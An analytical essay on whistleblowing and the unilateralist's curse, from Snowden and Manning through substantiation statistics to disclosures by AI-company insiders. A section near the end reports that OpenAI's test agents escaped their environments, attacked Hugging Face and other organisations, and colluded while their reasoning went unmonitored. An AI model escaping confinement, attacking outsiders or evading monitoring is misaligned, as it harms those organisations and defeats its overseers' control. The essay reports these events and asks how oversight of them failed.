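Edward Snowden worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents and let them decide what to publish. The first story revealed that the NSA was collecting bulk records of Americans' telephone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he ended up in Russia, which later made him a citizen.

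President Obama made the main charge against Snowden in a January 2014 speech, arguing that the country could not protect itself or conduct foreign policy if anyone who objected to a policy could disclose secrets on their own authority. This is close to the curse argument, because about 1.4 million people then held top-secret clearances, roughly a third of them contractors, and even a tiny rate of mistaken judgement among so many people would produce harmful leaks. Nobody had elected or appointed Snowden to weigh national security against privacy, either.

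The people who did have that authority had overseen the telephone programme poorly. The special surveillance court that had repeatedly approved it since 2006 met in secret and heard only the government's side. Some senators knew about the programme and objected, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling voters. Ordinary courts could do little either. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a related surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government had monitored them.

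The leak removed that obstacle. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Congress had never authorised the telephone programme, and the next month Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. Another appeals court ruled in 2020 that the programme had been illegal. The government's privacy oversight board had reported in 2014 that it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

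This doesn't settle whether Snowden was right to release everything he did. He also exposed surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad, and Congress renewed the main law behind it in 2018 and 2024. In 2016 the House intelligence committee concluded that most of the documents he took concerned military and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with anyone's privacy. The public's votes are supposed to justify Ellsberg's leak, but polls in January 2014 found Americans split almost evenly on whether Snowden's leaks had served the public interest. A leaker has to judge each document, and the case for Snowden is much stronger for the telephone records than for the rest.

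Nobody made that judgement about Chelsea Manning's disclosures. In 2010 Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, far more than one person could have read. Some had clear public value, such as a video of a helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. The collection also held about 250,000 diplomatic cables, many of which named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Newspapers working with WikiLeaks removed names at first, but in September 2011 WikiLeaks published all the cables unedited. The general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified in 2013 that he could not point to anyone killed as a result. A military court still sentenced Manning to 35 years, which President Obama later shortened. Ellsberg had read everything he leaked and knew which four volumes to keep back,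 but someone who releases documents unread cannot estimate their value.

### From state secrets to AI companies

The distinction between the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb article applies almost unchanged to AI companies. Some of their confidential material is evidence of conduct, such as a safety test that managers ignored or a public statement that contradicts an internal one. Other material is dangerous in itself, such as a model's trained parameters or instructions that make it help with a biological weapon. A document can contain both. An employee who wants the public to know that a model failed a safety test can usually say so without publishing the inputs that made it fail, just as the editors of The Progressive could have criticized nuclear secrecy without describing the bomb.

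A confidentiality label is also poor evidence that disclosure would be dangerous, whether a government or an AI company applies it. Kitrosser reports that the US government was creating about sixteen million new official secrets a year, and that people across the political spectrum accept that it classifies too much. Griswold defended the secrecy of the Pentagon Papers in court and later called them an instance of "massive overclassification". Companies have similar incentives to label too much as confidential, because they lose little by doing so and the label protects them from embarrassment as well as from competitors.

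The law treats leaks of state secrets very differently from disclosures by AI employees. No US statute makes every leak of classified information a crime, but the Espionage Act is broad enough to cover most of them. In a 1988 case that Kitrosser discusses, a federal appeals court upheld the prosecution of Samuel Morison, a government employee who had given satellite photographs to a British periodical. The majority held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not cover such a disclosure. AI employees mostly face contract law instead. Their employer can't send them to prison, but it can fire them, sue them and sometimes threaten their shares.

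Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, but the ordinary offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, which a leaker acting from conscience will usually lack. Since 2016, federal law has also protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This gives AI employees a lawful way to report to someone like the second judge in the curse argument. But much of what worries safety researchers may be legal, and the protection would not cover reporting it.

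Obama's charge is somewhat weaker when the secret belongs to a company. Officials who keep state secrets answer, at least indirectly, to voters, so a leaker overrides a decision that the public had some part in. AI executives answer to directors and investors, so an employee who discloses a danger overrides a decision on which the people at risk had no vote. But citizens have a strong claim to know what their own government does in their name, and no general claim to know a private firm's business. The case for an AI disclosure therefore depends on the danger to outsiders, and an employee who publishes a company's plans when there is no such danger has only broken a promise.

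These differences would shrink if the government classified AI work, because leaking it to a newspaper would then be a crime in most cases. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, people can lawfully take national security information to Congress or to a department's inspector general (an internal watchdog), but not to the press. Congress could go further and copy the Atomic Energy Act. In the Progressive case, the government argued that the act covered even information a journalist had assembled from public sources. A similar law for AI could therefore bind academics and outside testers who had never signed any agreement. Congress could also loosen the rules. Common Dreams reported that Representative Rashida Tlaib has introduced a bill, named after Ellsberg, to limit the Espionage Act.

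In the curse model, classification would also make both harmful and beneficial disclosures less likely. When 100 people can make a harmful disclosure with a true value of −2, the chance that at least one does is 90 per cent. If classification cuts the number with access to four, and fear of prison stops nine in ten of those who would otherwise act, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The same changes would cut the chance of a beneficial disclosure, with a true value of +2, from near certainty to about 34 per cent.

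The four people left would also find it harder to get another opinion, because they could not lawfully describe the problem to an outside expert, and everyone they could ask would hold a clearance that the government could withdraw. Like Ellsberg at RAND, they would have to imagine a vote among colleagues whose jobs depended on keeping the secret.

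## How often are whistleblowers right, and what happens to them?

If the curse argument is right, many of the people who speak up alone should turn out to be mistaken. The basic model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose half of all possible disclosures would do good, with a true value of +1, and half would do harm, with a true value of −1. If only one person can make each disclosure, 16 per cent of those that happen will be harmful. The share rises to 37 per cent with five people and to half with a hundred, because with that many somebody discloses almost everything.

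Records from other industries are the nearest thing to a test of the unilateralist's curse. But an investigator who substantiates a report confirms that its facts are right, whereas the curse concerns whether acting on them does good. The government's objection to Morland's hydrogen bomb article, for example, was not that he had got the physics wrong. Still, a disclosure whose facts are false will seldom do good, so the rate of false alarms is a rough minimum for the rate of mistakes.

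### Thirty notable cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. They researched each person for 90 to 180 minutes, mostly in interviews and news reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Many of the percentages below are ranges because some facts about the cases are unknown.

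The people in the sample were well placed to know what was happening. At least 90 per cent worked for the organisation they accused, and about 80 per cent of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, which fits the curse model's assumption of good intentions, but at least a third also had a grudge.

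Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, and the other half reported it outside at once. By their last attempt, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. The lists mostly contain people who were right, so the managers who did nothing about these reports were usually wrong.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly fired 20 to 30 per cent of them, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent but helped those of 17 to 30 per cent. Every tip in the sample had some effect on the wrongdoing, because Beri and Baker could find only successful cases. The improvement did not always last or spread, since at least 53 per cent of the organisations later faced another whistleblower. This is partly because the organisations were large, with a median of about 38,000 employees.

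A sample of notable cases cannot give the rate of false alarms, because people who wrongly accuse an employer rarely get onto a list of notable whistleblowers. Neither do people who are right but ignored. Beri and Baker acknowledge this. Their figures describe what happens to people who were right and became well known for it.

### Reports inside companies

Companies' own reporting systems give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, because they also record the reports that came to nothing. The largest collection of these records belongs to NAVEX, which sells such systems. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, investigators found 44 per cent of allegations correct or partly correct. This figure excludes reports with too little information to judge, so investigators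 confirmed a smaller share of all reports.

| Kind of internal report, 2025 | Share substantiated |
|---|---|
| *Median across organisations* | |
| All allegations | 44% |
| Reporter gave a name | 50% |
| Reporter was anonymous | 34% |
| Telephone hotline | 33% |
| Web form | 39% |
| Other routes, mostly in person | 60% |
| *Share of all reports of that type* | |
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
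| Health and safety | 64% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Discrimination | 32% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Investigators substantiate reports of physical danger much more often than reports of how one person treated another, perhaps because they can go and look at a blocked fire exit. The rate also depends heavily on who investigates. Investigators substantiated 8 per cent of allegations or fewer in the tenth of organisations with the lowest rates, and 83 per cent or more in the tenth with the highest. Employees' judgement probably doesn't vary that much between organisations.

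The employer is also judging its own case, which matters most for retaliation claims. The 16 per cent figure could mean that employees allege retaliation too readily or that companies are reluctant to find against their own managers.

*Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's study of NAVEX records, which covered more than 2 million reports to over 1,000 listed American firms between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a report based on what the reporter had heard from others than one based on the reporter's own experience. The likely reason is that people file trivial complaints about their own grievances but seldom about other people's. A former compliance officer told Stubben and Welch that "people don't submit petty or selfish secondhand accounts". People who saw a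 problem firsthand may also stay quiet because they took part in it.

This suggests that many false alarms inside companies come from self-interest, which the curse does not cover, and fewer from honest misjudgement. A secondhand report may also have been judged twice, in a sense, since one person noticed the problem and another thought it worth reporting.

Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that a firm with many internal reports does not necessarily have more problems. According to NAVEX's summary of the research, an increase of one standard deviation in the use of an internal reporting system was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. But it is hard to reconcile with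 the idea that firms suffer from too many people speaking up internally.

### Frauds that employees exposed

Another approach is to start from the wrongdoing and ask who exposed it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, did this for 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled cheaply, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed the most cases, 17 per cent, followed by the media and industry regulators with 13 per cent each, auditors with 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, with 7 per cent.

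They were strict about who counted. They credited the exposure of the fraud at the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They also could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the others they credited, so 17 per cent may be too low. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a more recent collection by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds from 143 countries and territories. Professional Security (2026) reports that 43 per cent of these frauds came to light through a tip and that more than half of the tips came from employees, so employees were the source of at least a fifth of the detections.

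These studies cannot give a false-alarm rate either, because they leave out accusations that came to nothing. They do offer some evidence of the opposite error, staying silent about real wrongdoing. In health care, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in all other industries. Dyck and his co-authors attribute the gap to a law that gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers from companies that defrauded it. If money makes that much difference, many employees elsewhere presumably know about frauds and say nothing.

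The 2007 version by Dyck and colleagues found that the rewards helped to expose frauds without increasing frivolous suits, whereas the curse argument would suggest that paying people to come forward also produces many more mistaken accusations. However, whistleblowers under this law must convince the government or a court before anyone pays them. The result therefore supports rewarding people who report to someone competent to judge their claims, but it supports rewarding leaks much less.

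### Tips to regulators

Regulators publish figures on what became of the tips they received, and the figures vary widely. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), closed 1,252 whistleblowing cases in the year to March 2026. According to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026), 5 per cent led to significant action, such as enforcement, 37 per cent led to lesser steps, such as a visit to the firm, and 3 per cent did not indicate harm. The false-alarm rate could be higher than 3 per cent, because another 53 per cent "informed" the regulator's work without leading to direct action, and nobody announced whether those reports were true.

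How often reports lead to action depends as much on the regulator's habits as on the whistleblowers' judgement. *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the FCA took significant action in 56 of the cases it closed between April and June 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of the previous year. Whistleblowers are very unlikely to have become that much more accurate in three months.

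The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips, but two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The agency paid awards to 48 people that year. These figures don't show how often whistleblowers are right, because the agency pays only when a case brings in more than $1 million in penalties, and a tip can be accurate without leading to a case of that size.

The share of whistleblower complaints that are upheld varies most in aviation. AVweb's *FAA Needs To Heed Whistleblowers* reports figures published in 2012 by the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal employees. Since 2007 the office had received 89 disclosures about aviation safety from staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It sent 44 of them to the Department of Transportation, which substantiated 39 of the 44 (89 per cent) at least in part. AVweb's *Report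 Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints* describes a Seattle Times analysis of 728 complaints to the FAA from 2020 to 2023, of which only about 8.5 per cent led to a finding that someone broke the rules.

Much of this difference comes from which cases each calculation counts. The 89 per cent excludes the 45 disclosures that the office did not refer. If all of those were wrong, the rate would be 44 per cent. The 8.5 per cent includes the nearly 40 per cent of complaints that the FAA dismissed before looking into the facts. The Seattle Times noted, in a passage that Whistleblower Network News quotes, that it is impossible to know how many of the dismissed complaints had merit. A complaint can also be accurate without showing that anyone broke a rule. The FAA disputes parts of the newspaper's account.

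These figures don't give a single false-alarm rate. When investigators examine reports properly, they often confirm between a fifth and a half of the claims they can judge, and more when the problem is physical. The curse model predicts roughly this for a large group, but we would also expect it if the curse had no effect and most suspicions were simply wrong. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody records the suspicions people keep to themselves.

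### What speaking up costs

In the study by Dyck and his co-authors, 45 per cent of the employees who exposed frauds did not give their names. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the company was alleged to have fired the person, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties. Many said that they would not do it again. The 82 per cent figure and Beri and Baker's 57 to 67 per cent both come from people whose accusations became public, so they probably overstate the danger of an ordinary complaint to a manager, though they may understate it for people who lost their jobs and never attracted attention.

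Neither study gives separate retaliation figures for internal and external reports, and a simple comparison of the two would be hard to interpret. Many whistleblowers report internally first and go outside later, sometimes because their employer has already punished them. Retaliation for an internal report could then be counted as retaliation for going to the press.

Anonymity is the clearest difference between routes. An employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify, but investigators confirm anonymous reports less often, and in the median organisation only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters return to the system to follow up. Investigators confirm in-person reports most often, but people who report that way have almost no anonymity. Going anonymously to a journalist or a website isn't reliably safe. Four of Beri and Baker's thirty whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them,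 the US intelligence leakers Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, lost it.

Proving retaliation is difficult even when an outside body judges the claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigates claims that nuclear employers have punished workers for raising safety concerns. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 states that only 41 per cent of such claims at reactors gave enough facts to suggest retaliation, and that by the end of April 2025 the agency had not substantiated any claim from 2024. Most of the claims that warranted investigation were still open, and workers had withdrawn their complaints in 83 per cent of the few that were closed.

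### Warnings about harm that has not happened

Nuclear regulation is also the best guide to warnings about disasters that have not occurred. Between 2020 and 2024 the NRC substantiated about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of concerns about other users of nuclear materials. Inspectors can confirm a concern before an accident by checking whether a plant is following its procedures. Similarly, investigators could confirm that helicopters were flying with badly installed night-vision systems before any of them crashed. A warning system can be worth having even if about four in five reactor concerns go unconfirmed, because an inspection costs very little compared with a meltdown.

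The inspector confirms that someone has broken a rule, and the rule exists because engineers have already worked out what makes a reactor or an aircraft dangerous. Some warnings about AI can be checked in the same way. If an employee says that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, an investigator can settle the matter from the company's files. But there is no agreed procedure for checking an employee's warning that the next model may escape human control.

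Waiting to see what happens doesn't settle whether a warning was right either. Suppose an employee warns that each new model carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and a colleague thinks the risk is zero. If the employee is right and the risks are independent, there is still a 60 per cent chance that ten models will cause no disaster. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should, after ten safe releases, still give the employee a 37 per cent chance of being right. And if the company listens and fixes the fault, a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

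## What have AI company insiders disclosed, and what followed?

Nobody publishes figures on how often warnings from inside AI companies are substantiated, so the evidence is a short list of cases. Most of the well-documented cases since 2024 come from OpenAI. That may partly reflect the company's conduct, but OpenAI also began as a nonprofit with a safety mission, hired people who cared about it, and gets a lot of press attention.

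### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Like other leavers, he received a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him indefinitely from criticising OpenAI, even using public facts (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). Anyone who didn't sign within sixty days stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and wrote about it on LessWrong. AIWI estimates that he put about $2 million at risk, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

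People who signed also promised to keep the agreement itself secret. AIWI cites a LessWrong post which says the terms bound more than 500 former employees for life. In the basic curse model, a secret that 500 people could usefully disclose comes out almost at once. This one stayed secret because everyone who kept their shares had also promised silence, so only someone willing to lose the money could disclose it.

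Vox reported the full story in May 2024. Altman wrote on X that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company papers with the clause and his signature. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI counts only five former employees who are publicly confirmed to have been released from the terms, though most have little reason to announce it. Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise left the law unchanged, so any AI company could write similar terms again. Fear of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the company would lose.

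Kokotajlo's disclosure is one of the easiest to defend. He revealed the terms of a contract but no technical secrets, he took the financial risk himself, and OpenAI conceded the point within weeks.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven of the thirteen gave their names, including Kokotajlo. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

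In the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, the signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, tolerate open criticism, and set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contested demand, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that people should use a good anonymous channel first once one existed.

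Under this order, someone else would judge an employee's concern before it became public, which would remove much of the curse. But the signatories did not say who decides that the other processes have failed. If each employee decides, the least patient of those who share a worry will publish.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signatories for giving so few details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Some staff, he said, suspected that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into it before anyone had tested the model properly. Microsoft at first denied this, but later acknowledged to the newspaper that it had run a small test that the two companies'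 joint safety board had not reviewed. The signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements for the lack of detail. That is plausible, because OpenAI still required them to keep its secrets after it dropped the ban on criticism.

Bullock and Arnold think the exit agreements helped convince lawmakers that AI whistleblowers needed legal protection, and a bipartisan federal bill followed in 2025. But AIWI says the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on legislation is unknown.

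### Aschenbrenner's side and OpenAI's

On the day the letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired in April for leaking, published a 165-page paper on the path to superintelligence. He also gave his version of the dismissal in a podcast. The blogger thezvi summarised that account in *OpenAI #8* and highlighted, besides the security memo, Aschenbrenner's refusal to sign the staff letter demanding the board's resignation after it removed Altman. The blogger cautioned that this was one side of the story and that OpenAI had not replied after more than a week. In July an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure.

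Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he sent a document to outsiders, but disagree about whether it was confidential. Aschenbrenner says he had removed anything sensitive, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because the company had announced a four-year plan for controlling superintelligence.

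If he is right, the leak did almost no harm, but that doesn't make the dismissal a pretext. A company can reasonably worry that an employee who decides alone what is sensitive might next leak something more important. Still, it can't expect others to learn from the dismissal if it never says which line was secret.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report to the agency. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had the complaint,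 said the company's practices appeared to have a chilling effect.

Of the 2024 disclosures, the SEC complaint comes closest to the arrangement the curse argument favours. The SEC could demand the contracts and compare them with its own rule without revealing any company secrets to the public. A mistaken complaint would have cost OpenAI some legal fees. However, the SEC protects investors and has no expertise in whether a model is dangerous, so the complainants could use this route only because their concern was also about a breach of securities rules. The agency usually says nothing about a complaint unless it brings a case, so outsiders cannot judge what this one achieved.

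### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported the firing the following month (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). The company also told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

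As far as the public record goes, Beiermeister only objected internally, so the unilateralist's curse hardly applies. If OpenAI fired her for objecting, it retaliated against the behaviour that companies say they want. If OpenAI's account is right, the case has nothing to do with safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is true because the evidence is in a personnel file. Tech Brew mentions that OpenAI had also just dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, whose leader said the work was wrapping up, but that isn't evidence of why Beiermeister was fired.

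### AIWI's twenty-two cases

AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than seventy it reviewed. The six with named whistleblowers go back to 2018 and involve large technology companies as well as frontier AI companies.

| Whistleblower and company | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | He resigned after about a month of asking questions internally, and Google ended the project |
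| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on AI risks | She lost her job, 7,000 people signed a letter, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew that its products did harm and concealed it | Her testimony influenced European and British law |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but cannot find work |
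| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator made violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept the product on sale |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Exit agreements | OpenAI faced public scrutiny, and legislators took up the issue |

AIWI found that in all six cases, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company then changed something. Three of the six later founded organisations, and one still works for the company they complained about. All six gave someone else a chance to judge before they acted alone, which roughly follows the principle of conformity.

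The collection has the same bias as the thirty cases that Beri and Baker studied, because warnings that came to nothing rarely become case studies. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side. It also credits whistleblowers generously, saying that Haugen's testimony "directly shaped" the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, months before she went public, though she may have strengthened it.

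The sixteen anonymous cases all date from March 2025 to February 2026, and all reached the public through journalists. Six involve OpenAI and five involve Elon Musk's company xAI. In one case, insiders told reporters that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. In another, more than thirty current and former workers said that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. A leaked Meta document of about 200 pages showed that the company permitted its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. After journalists reported on the document, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation.

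AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. Sixteen cases in a year against six since 2018 looks like a sharp rise, but more reporters now cover AI, and some of the sixteen concern business more than danger, such as the slow start of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. The examples AIWI describes are reassuring about harm, because the insiders revealed evidence of how companies behaved and none disclosed a model's parameters or a recipe for misuse. If some of the leakers were wrong, they mostly damaged reputations.

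Staying anonymous is becoming harder for leakers. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories with internal material and identify which employees had access to the leaked information. Such a tool can narrow the suspects from a whole company to a few people. It will deter leakers whether or not they are right, and may deter people who would tell a reporter about a danger as much as people who would sell a product plan.

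### The emails before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The workers said OpenAI added no security measures. Models then escaped from their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

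In this case, the employees' warning of future harm came close to describing what happened. They had named the activity (testing) and the weakness (monitoring). It is less certain that more monitoring would have stopped the agents, but there is some evidence that it mattered. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers say that OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents involved even after catching them breaking out of confinement to collude.

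The emails are also the kind of warning people remember because it proved right. Executives at a large AI company probably receive many warnings, and nobody has counted those that came to nothing. An executive who stopped testing after every worried email would struggle to release anything. But these employees asked for closer monitoring, not a halt, so agreeing would have taken some time and had few other drawbacks for OpenAI.

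The two employees seem to have behaved much as the curse argument recommends. They told people with the authority to act, and nothing in the report suggests that they went to the press when those people refused. The exchange became public only in late September, after the break-in, through workers who were not authorized to speak. If the two employees had published their concerns in the spring, they could have offered only a prediction. Outsiders could not have checked it, though a regulator with the power to inspect the tests could have.

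Outside security researchers who found flaws in OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the company at first disregarded their reports too. Some of the flaws let them read employees' internal messages. OpenAI's later changes, such as reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, followed the break-in, not the warnings.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 12 September Altman called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 29 September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the contact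 for the outside evaluator METR.

OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it fired handled information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A research leader told staff in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

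The three former employees give different accounts of what the company told them. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without examples, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and that the implication was that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been arranging a commitment between several companies to keep AI reasoning readable by humans, and Koch reports that he worked on it with OpenAI's top executives and board.

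Unlike the other cases, Wang's does not involve evaluators. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Koch reports that Wang also says she opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes. If her account is complete, the offence was very small, but OpenAI says there was more than one violation, and no outsider has seen its list.

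On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and wrote that they did not believe they had exceeded their job mandates. They were more worried that the company would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR. They asked it to keep its models open to monitoring, admit outside evaluators as promised, and let its safety researchers talk freely with people elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

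The two accounts therefore disagree much more about facts than about policy, and most of the facts are undisclosed. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, or whether anybody suffered harm. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR when Fortune asked, although two of the three say they were told the reason was contact with outside organisations. METR declined to comment. Companies often have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public, such as privacy and the risk of a lawsuit, but these don't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the three themselves. Balesni invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

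Twenty House Democrats took up the case at the end of October in a letter asking Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on new models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). As members of the minority party, they could not compel the company to open its files.

### Authorised contact or leak?

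The October dismissals show that it can be hard to establish whether someone has acted alone, which the curse model assumes everyone knows. An employee who sends information to an evaluator has overridden everyone else if the company meant to keep it private, but has not acted alone if the company wanted the evaluator to have it.

Both accounts of Korbak's conduct could be partly true. OpenAI's statement is about procedures and Korbak's reply is about his role, and someone with the right role can still disclose more than they were permitted to. Suppose a company appoints an engineer to help an evaluator investigate an incident and allows the engineer to share logs of what the agents did. The evaluator then asks how the company monitors its next model, which may have the same weakness, and the engineer answers. That answer may have gone beyond the investigation. The engineer might call it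 doing the job thoroughly, and a security officer might call it a leak.

Google had a similar dispute in 2020. According to AIWI, Timnit Gebru had her manager's approval for a paper on the risks of language models before executives blocked it. Google's head of AI said the paper had not gone through the required two-week review. The two sides also disagreed about whether Google had fired her or she had resigned. Similarly, Aschenbrenner says he followed normal practice at OpenAI when he sent his document out for comment.

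The curse can also affect how people read their own instructions. If ten employees deal with outside evaluators, and each has an independent one in twenty chance of wrongly thinking they may share a particular file, the chance that at least one of them sends it is about 40 per cent. The person who reads the instructions most broadly determines what gets out, even though all ten believe they are obeying the rules. This gives a company a real reason to enforce limits on what staff share, even if all its safety staff are honest.

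But the company is a poor judge of where the boundary lies when the evaluator is investigating the company. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach, decided the penalty and kept the evidence. Nolan argues the firings show that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch gives examples from the same summer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Given that record, the public may reasonably think an employee told an evaluator what it needed to know, even if the company sincerely believes the employee said too much.

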